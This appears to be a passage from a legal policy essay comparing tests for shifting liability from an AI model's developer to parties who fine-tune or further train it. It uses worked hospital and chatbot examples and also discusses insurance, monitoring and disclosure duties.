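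Researchers would need a comparison group, and delays in adopting the directive might provide one. Hospitals in member states that miss the deadline will stay under older national law for a time, while hospitals elsewhere come under the new rules. A survey of both groups could show whether hospitals under the new rules trained fewer models or tested them more. It would have to begin soon, to establish how the groups differed before the new rules applied. Researchers would also have to ask whether each hospital had changed a model's weights or only its instructions, since the American category of "self-developed" AI can include both.

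## When responsibility should pass to the party that trains the model further

Courts will probably have to decide who pays for the first injuries from modified models before anyone finishes such a survey. Legislators and researchers have proposed several tests for when responsibility should pass from the developer to the modifier. These tests give different results in the five cases below, each involving an injury caused by a model's error.

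- Inherited flaw: A model tends to drop medicines from long lists. A hospital downloads it and fine-tunes it on 2,000 discharge notes, but the flaw remains, and a note leaves out a blood thinner.
- Weakened safeguards: A software firm downloads a model and fine-tunes it on a few hundred letters from a pharmacy chain to its customers. The resulting chatbot gives a teenager a dangerous fasting plan that the original model would have refused to write.
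- Safer retraining: A large firm downloads a medical model and retrains it with 40% as much compute as the developer used. The share of notes with a missing medicine falls from 2% to 1%, but one of the remaining errors causes a stroke.
- Hosted learning: A model on the developer's servers keeps learning from corrections by doctors at many hospitals. It picks up a mistake from them and gets a patient's dose wrong.
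- Monitoring only: A hospital uses a model as supplied, reads a sample of its notes every week and corrects the faults it finds, but it misses one.

The table shows who would pay the victim under each test. A careless deployer could also owe damages for negligence, whichever test applied.

| Who is responsible | Inherited flaw | Weakened safeguards | Safer retraining | Hosted learning | Monitoring only |
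|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The modifier, if it trained the model enough | Developer | Developer | Firm | Developer | Developer |
| The modifier, if it made a substantial change or gave the model a new purpose | Hospital as well, if the purpose was new | Firm, unless the developer foresaw the change | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Whoever controls the weights | Hospital | Firm | Firm | Developer | Whoever holds the weights |
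| Whoever added the risk | Developer | Firm | Developer, except for new kinds of error | Developer | Developer |
| Everyone, according to how specifically they shaped the behaviour | Mostly developer | Mostly firm | Both | Mostly developer | Mostly developer |
| The developer, with a claim against a careless modifier | Developer | Developer, which may recover from the firm | Developer | Developer | Developer |

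### The amount of training

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution would have made a trainer's responsibility grow with the length of the training. The Commission's threshold of one third of the original compute applies only to regulation, but a legislature could also use it to decide who pays damages.

A proportional rule would hardly touch ordinary modifiers. Our hospital's fine-tuning on ten million tokens took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the original training. If the two parties shared a loss of €100,000 in proportion to compute, the hospital would owe

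100,000 × (4.2 × 10¹⁸) / (6.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ €0.07.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a party has influenced a model. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model. Most of these raised test scores more than using five times the compute in the original training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A compute threshold makes the wrong party responsible in two of the five cases. The developer remains liable after the software firm weakens the safeguards, and the large firm becomes liable although it made its model safer. The threshold gives a hospital no reason to give up a small fine-tune, but a firm near the threshold has a reason to stop training early, even if more training would remove more errors. Courts could apply the test easily if the developer disclosed how much compute it used.

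### Substantial change or new purpose

This test, which existing EU law uses, gives a hospital a stronger reason to use the model as supplied than most of the other tests do. In the inherited-flaw case, a hospital that had trained an office assistant to write discharge notes would have to prove that its training had not affected the part that failed.

The test also depends on what the developer foresaw. A developer may stay responsible for weakened safeguards if its risk assessment listed them as a likely effect of fine-tuning, but may avoid responsibility if it never considered the risk. Courts could make this less likely by treating a failure to consider a well-known danger as a defect in the original product.

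A hospital needs to know before it starts training a model whether a court would consider the change substantial. Judges can decide this, since they have experience with rebuilt machines, but only after an injury.

### Control over the weights

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. It argues that if a layer fails, the party that controls it should be liable. A company would not be responsible for layers it cannot control merely because it is recorded as the owner of the finished system. *Surgery* (2026), a technical paper on harmful fine-tuning, similarly places "complete responsibility" for safety on the provider when customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the model.

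This works well for hosted learning, because the developer decides which corrections the model learns from and can reverse an update. But a developer that controls the weights still does not fully control what the model learns. *Surgery* assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples in a customer's data from the harmless ones. Doctors who correct notes carelessly could therefore make the model worse for other hospitals without their own hospital facing any consequences.

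The results are worse with downloaded weights. The hospital pays for an inherited flaw it could not have seen, and would do so even if it had never trained the model. It can avoid this liability by renting a hosted model instead. Aarau kept its patients' records on its own hardware, but this rule would give hospitals a reason to send records to an outside company. The test's main advantage is that a court can usually find out who holds a file.

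### Criteria for picking out risky modifiers

Williams and colleagues compared several criteria for deciding which modifiers to regulate. They thought a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to evade, and not cover too many people. The table below lists the main criteria they compared.

| Criterion | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's size | Reaches those with the most resources | Tells little about risk |
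| Control over the weights | Reaches those best able to reduce risk | May penalise open models; misses changes made through hosted services |
| Cost, compute or amount of data | Easy to measure | Misses cheap but harmful changes; modifiers can stop just below the limit |
| Type of change, such as altered safeguards | Tracks some risks fairly well | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques may escape it |
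| Type of data, such as material on biological weapons | Targets riskier training | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | Requires testing, and only after the change |
| Open-ended release of the modified model | May predict harmful use | Misses risky models that modifiers release in other ways |
| Compute or size of the original model | Larger models are generally more capable | Ignores what the modifier did |
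| Modifications the developer permits | Easy to measure | Catches minor changes too; may lead developers to forbid more |
| Developer's controls over modification | Rewards modifiers for choosing models with controls | May penalise open models |

Since every criterion has a serious weakness, Williams and colleagues suggest combining several. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was regulated and the modifier either knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or had other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the developer, a large gain in skills useful for dangerous tasks, and heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the change had not created an unacceptable risk or that it had dealt with that risk.

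Williams and colleagues designed their proposal for regulators who worry about cyberattacks and weapons, and it would not fit claims for damages as well. The software firm in our example did not know that it was weakening the safeguards, so its responsibility would depend mostly on whether the developer had warned it. A hospital that avoided risky changes would face little liability, so it would have no reason to customise or monitor the model less. Courts often decide what somebody knew, but the term "unacceptable risk" would give them little guidance about a missing medicine. Williams and colleagues also found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", so there is little experience on which to base the limits.

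### The risk that the change added

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also combine a number with a judgement. They reject treating every fine-tune as substantial until the modifier proves otherwise, because many small firms could not do the testing. They also reject relying on compute alone, because a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour drastically.

Their alternative, the compute and consequence scanning test, keeps the one-third threshold but adds a review of how the change could harm people. The review comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier becomes the model's provider if it exceeds the threshold or the review reveals major risks.

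Under Hacker and Holweg's test, fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally count as a minor change, but fine-tuning on heavily biased data would not, however little compute it took. A change that involves no training can also fail the test, such as connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. If a change reduces several risks and increases one, they would still treat it as minor, provided the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. They also want anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act to count as a manufacturer under the product liability directive.

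The review takes place before the model is used, so it can only find dangers that someone has thought of. A firm that fine-tuned a model on harmless pharmacy letters might pass the review in good faith even though the training had weakened the model's safeguards. For damages, Hacker and Holweg therefore add a comparison of the original and modified models after harm has occurred. If the original model does not produce the harmful output, the modifier pays. If the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the developer pays. If both contributed, they can be jointly liable.

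Suppose that experts run the stroke patient's record 1,000 times through each model. The original leaves out the blood thinner in 20 runs and the fine-tuned version in 60. The chance that the omission came from the fine-tuning is then roughly

(60 − 20) / 60 ≈ 67%.

The court could hold both parties liable to the patient and make the hospital bear two thirds of the loss. The comparison between the original model and the further-trained one would need enough runs, since a difference between one omission in 50 and three in 50 could easily be chance. The experts would also have to give the original model suitable instructions, because a general model with poor instructions may fail for reasons unrelated to its weights.

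Retraining can make a model safer overall and still introduce new errors, which makes it hard to decide who should pay. Suppose the original model makes 200 errors in 10,000 patient notes and the retrained one makes 100, of which 80 are errors the original also made and 20 are new. The firm that retrained it has prevented 120 errors and caused 20. If a court compares only how the two models handle the injured patient's record, the firm pays for the 20 and gets no credit for the 120. If it compares their total risk, the firm pays nothing and the developer pays for the 20 errors its own model did not make. Comparing them on the patient's record seems fairer to the developer, which still bears most of the loss because its model also made the other 80 errors.

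Under this test, the deployer has little reason to give up useful training, but the size of the payment affects whether it monitors. In the earlier example, the chance of harm was 3% with the model as supplied, 4% after customising, and 1.5% after customising and monitoring. A hospital that pays only for the extra percentage point keeps 7,500 − 1,000 = 6,500 without monitoring. If it monitors, it adds no risk but still keeps 6,500, so it gains nothing. If it had to pay for all the harm whenever its system was riskier than the original, it would keep 3,500 without monitoring and 6,500 with it. The harsher rule would therefore lead the hospital both to train and to monitor.

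Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies of their original models, which take up between gigabytes and terabytes, to keep them available for the comparison. If a developer had not deposited a copy, a new law could presume that the fault was in its model. The developer could rebut this presumption with adequate documentation or by showing its evidence confidentially to a neutral expert, so it would not have to publish the model.

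### Shares for everyone who shaped the behaviour

Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over AI and social media, argues that people put their intentions into an AI system at five layers, and that the people at each layer should answer for their part. He rejects the idea that responsibility passes at a single moment.

| Layer | Who acts | Counterpart in child-rearing | What they answer for |
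|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investor, developer | Parents' basic choices, such as language and values | The system's basic abilities, tendencies and known failures |
| Training and alignment | Developer | Upbringing, schooling, rewards and corrections | The same |
| Deployment | Provider, deployer | Rules of a school or club | The choice of use and audience, safeguards and warnings |
| Use | User | Directions from a teacher, coach or friend | Instructions and deliberate misuse |
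| Duty of care | User, operator | Decisive correction at signs of failure | Watching the results and acting on them |

He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the result of a throw, while the maker of a die with only one possible result knows what will come up. The more specifically a party aimed at the output that caused harm, the larger its share of the responsibility. If a party did not aim at that output, its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known about the risk.

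A court would apply this by answering three traditional questions: whether the conduct was attributable to this party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party deserves. Hilbert gives the example of a parent who lends a car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons. The parent may be liable as the car's owner, or for teaching badly, handing over the car too early, or failing to supervise. A hospital could similarly be at fault for its training data, putting the model on the wards too soon, or not reading the notes.

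Post-deployment training is hard to place in Hilbert's scheme, which assigns the training layer to the developer, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model acts in both the training and deployment layers. He recognises the problem, describing a supply chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The difficulty of proving each company's share of responsibility is the first of four gaps he finds in current law. He suggests borrowing from Superfund by making each contributor liable for its share and requiring it to prove any claim that it owes less.

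His scheme gives the hospital some reason not to fine-tune the model for discharge notes, because doing so shapes the output more specifically and so raises the hospital's share of responsibility. But the hospital has a duty of care whether or not it trains the model, so it cannot escape responsibility by refusing to look at the notes.

The scheme would be expensive to apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harm is difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information on how companies manage risk is not public. Hilbert replies that the law has always divided fault by rules of thumb, without requiring exact probabilities. American compensation for radiation exposure, for example, is paid once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. Such rules would help the patient more than the hospital, since a hospital deciding whether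 to train a model would still have little idea whether its share of the fault would be 10% or 60%.

### Keeping the developer liable

The simplest rule for the patient would keep the developer liable however much others trained its model, though the developer could then recover its payment from a careless modifier. Hacker and Holweg argue, when discussing regulation, that one developer can often remove a fault at the source more cheaply than a thousand customers can separately. That argument also supports this liability rule, although they do not propose it.

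A careful hospital would pay nothing under this rule, so it would have no reason to stop training the model. If the software firm had never retested its chatbot's refusals, it would have to repay the developer. Courts could handle both steps, because the patient would not need to know who had trained what, and the developer's claim would be an ordinary negligence dispute.

The developer is the party that might withdraw. It could forbid fine-tuning, as Williams and colleagues fear, close the service or stop publishing weights. A developer that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover the risk. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a further danger, that a malicious company could fine-tune an open model on illegal material and sell access to it while claiming that it was the unmodified original. A developer that could not prove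 the deception would be liable for that company's product.

A compromise would keep the developer liable where it hosts the model or sells the further training, since it can then inspect the result and charge for the risk. For downloaded weights, comparing the original and modified models gives more sensible results in the five cases than the other tests do, though several incentives would still need correcting.

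### Protecting monitoring, and corrections that work

Monitoring should not by itself make a deployer responsible as a manufacturer. None of the tests does this directly, but monitoring records can still be used against the deployer. Reed and colleagues explain that monitoring can produce documented proof that a firm knew about a fault, where otherwise the question would be whether it should have known. If a bank finds bias in checks required by the UK's financial regulator, the finding could also reveal breaches of the AI Act and data protection law. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 German ruling that required Google to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. If liability begins when a deployer learns of a problem, the deployer can delay liability by not monitoring.

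A hospital could abuse this protection by discovering that its model leaves blood thinners out of patients' notes and then doing nothing for months. The law should therefore protect monitoring but not a failure to act on the results. It could also treat a hospital that never checks as if it knew whatever reasonable monitoring would have revealed, so that not checking would give it no legal advantage. Courts would have to decide what monitoring was reasonable, which is easier when the duty is specific, such as comparing each note with the patient's prescriptions.

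The protection should also extend to further training that corrects a fault. Otherwise a hospital could discover the missing medicines without risking a manufacturer's liability, but would risk it by retraining the model to include them. The hospital could qualify for protection by showing that the corrected model did better on the same test and no worse on a broader one.

### Safe limits for further training

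Developers could also tell modifiers in advance which changes are safe. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers leave a margin in their safety tests for likely modifications and state where that margin ends. They compare this to American rules for food additives, which require makers to give directions that keep food producers within safe amounts. A safe harbour could free a hospital from a manufacturer's liability if the hospital stayed within the stated limits and ran the recommended tests.

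A developer might set the limits so narrowly that nobody could work within them. Courts could ignore limits that contradicted the developer's own advertising, an approach the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already take to excluded uses. Changes outside the limits could be handled as they are in aviation, where anyone who wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate and must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the new part works.

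### Good records and the burden of proof

Hilbert would presume a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Besides helping patients, a presumption could reward modifiers for testing. If a hospital had tested the original and modified models in the same way and kept the results, courts could presume that a fault present in both came from the developer.

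A record-keeping requirement could produce paperwork instead of safety, particularly if courts accepted any large file. The law should therefore require a few records that are useful in themselves: the original model, the test cases, the outputs from before and after further training, and a log of faults and corrections. A developer could then rerun the tests and challenge selective results.

Small organisations would find even this difficult. Hacker and Holweg suggest that these organisations use templates and a shorter review of consequences, while their liability stays the same. That seems right, because a patient's injury is no less serious when the clinic is small. But it means a clinic without technical staff may be wise to leave the training to someone else.

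### Joint liability

Joint liability spares the patient from having to find out who caused the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also gives an economic justification for it. When several parties can each reduce a risk, one that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. Hilbert also accepts joint liability where nobody can separate the parties' contributions.

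Joint liability can make the richer party pay for the poorer one. If the software firm is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss from the safeguards that the firm weakened, and it may respond by refusing to deal with small firms. Without joint liability, the injured teenager would bear that loss. Legislators could limit the developer's exposure by making it jointly liable only if it hosted the model, profited from the training or contributed to the fault.

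Joint liability also needs a clear rule for who finally bears the damages, because sharing them weakens each party's incentive to be careful. Hacker and Holweg would let the modifier and the deployer reclaim everything from the developer if the original model already produced the same discriminatory output. If only the modifier introduced the fault, the developer and the deployer should be able to reclaim everything from the modifier.

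### Compulsory insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance but covering everyone in the supply chain. A fund would compensate people harmed by uninsured robots, and those who contributed to a fund might get limited liability. Hilbert mentions two American precedents, a common fund that nuclear operators pay into and a vaccine injury fund financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

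Insurance would help most with modifiers that cannot pay, but it can also remove their reason to be careful, as it seems to do for French parents. Suppose that our hospital is strictly liable and pays the same premium whether or not it monitors its customised model. Monitoring costs 1,000 and saves it nothing. A deductible, the part of each loss that the hospital must pay itself, would restore the incentive if it were large enough. Monitoring lowers the chance of harm by 2.5 percentage points, so the hospital breaks even when the deductible is €40,000:

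0.025 × 40,000 = 1,000.

The start-up with assets of only 30,000 could not pay that much. For such a firm, the premium itself has to depend on monitoring. If the insurer charged the expected harm, 4,000 without monitoring and 1,500 with it, the start-up would save 2,500 on its premium by spending 1,000 on monitoring. It would also have another reason to keep logs, because the insurer would need to see them.

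Insurers have few past claims from which to calculate such premiums. If they overcharge as a precaution, compulsory cover could drive small modifiers out of business. A shared fund could carry part of the risk at first, but it should still charge more to those who do not monitor their models, so that careful hospitals do not subsidise careless ones.

### Sharing the developer's test results

Knowing where a model tends to fail helps the party that trains it further to supervise it. Amendments to the AI Act already require some information sharing for high-risk systems, but a hospital that uses a model to write discharge notes may fall outside those rules. A broader duty would require the developer to share its test results, the model's known failures, and any faults it discovers after release.

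Reed and colleagues describe an indirect way to do this. Britain's financial regulator requires banks that outsource computing to ensure that suppliers tell them about developments that could seriously affect the service. Suppliers responded with special contract terms for financial firms. Health authorities could require hospitals to obtain similar terms from developers. A small hospital would have little bargaining power unless many others asked for the same terms, and no hospital could negotiate them with an anonymous volunteer who publishes model weights.

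Developers can reasonably object that their test results reveal trade secrets and show attackers where the safeguards are weak. They could share the sensitive parts confidentially and publish the rest, such as a list of medicines the model tends to omit, which is of little use to an attacker. A more serious problem is that developers may look for fewer faults if they must disclose every one they find. The law would therefore have to prescribe a minimum set of tests and presume against any developer that had not run them.
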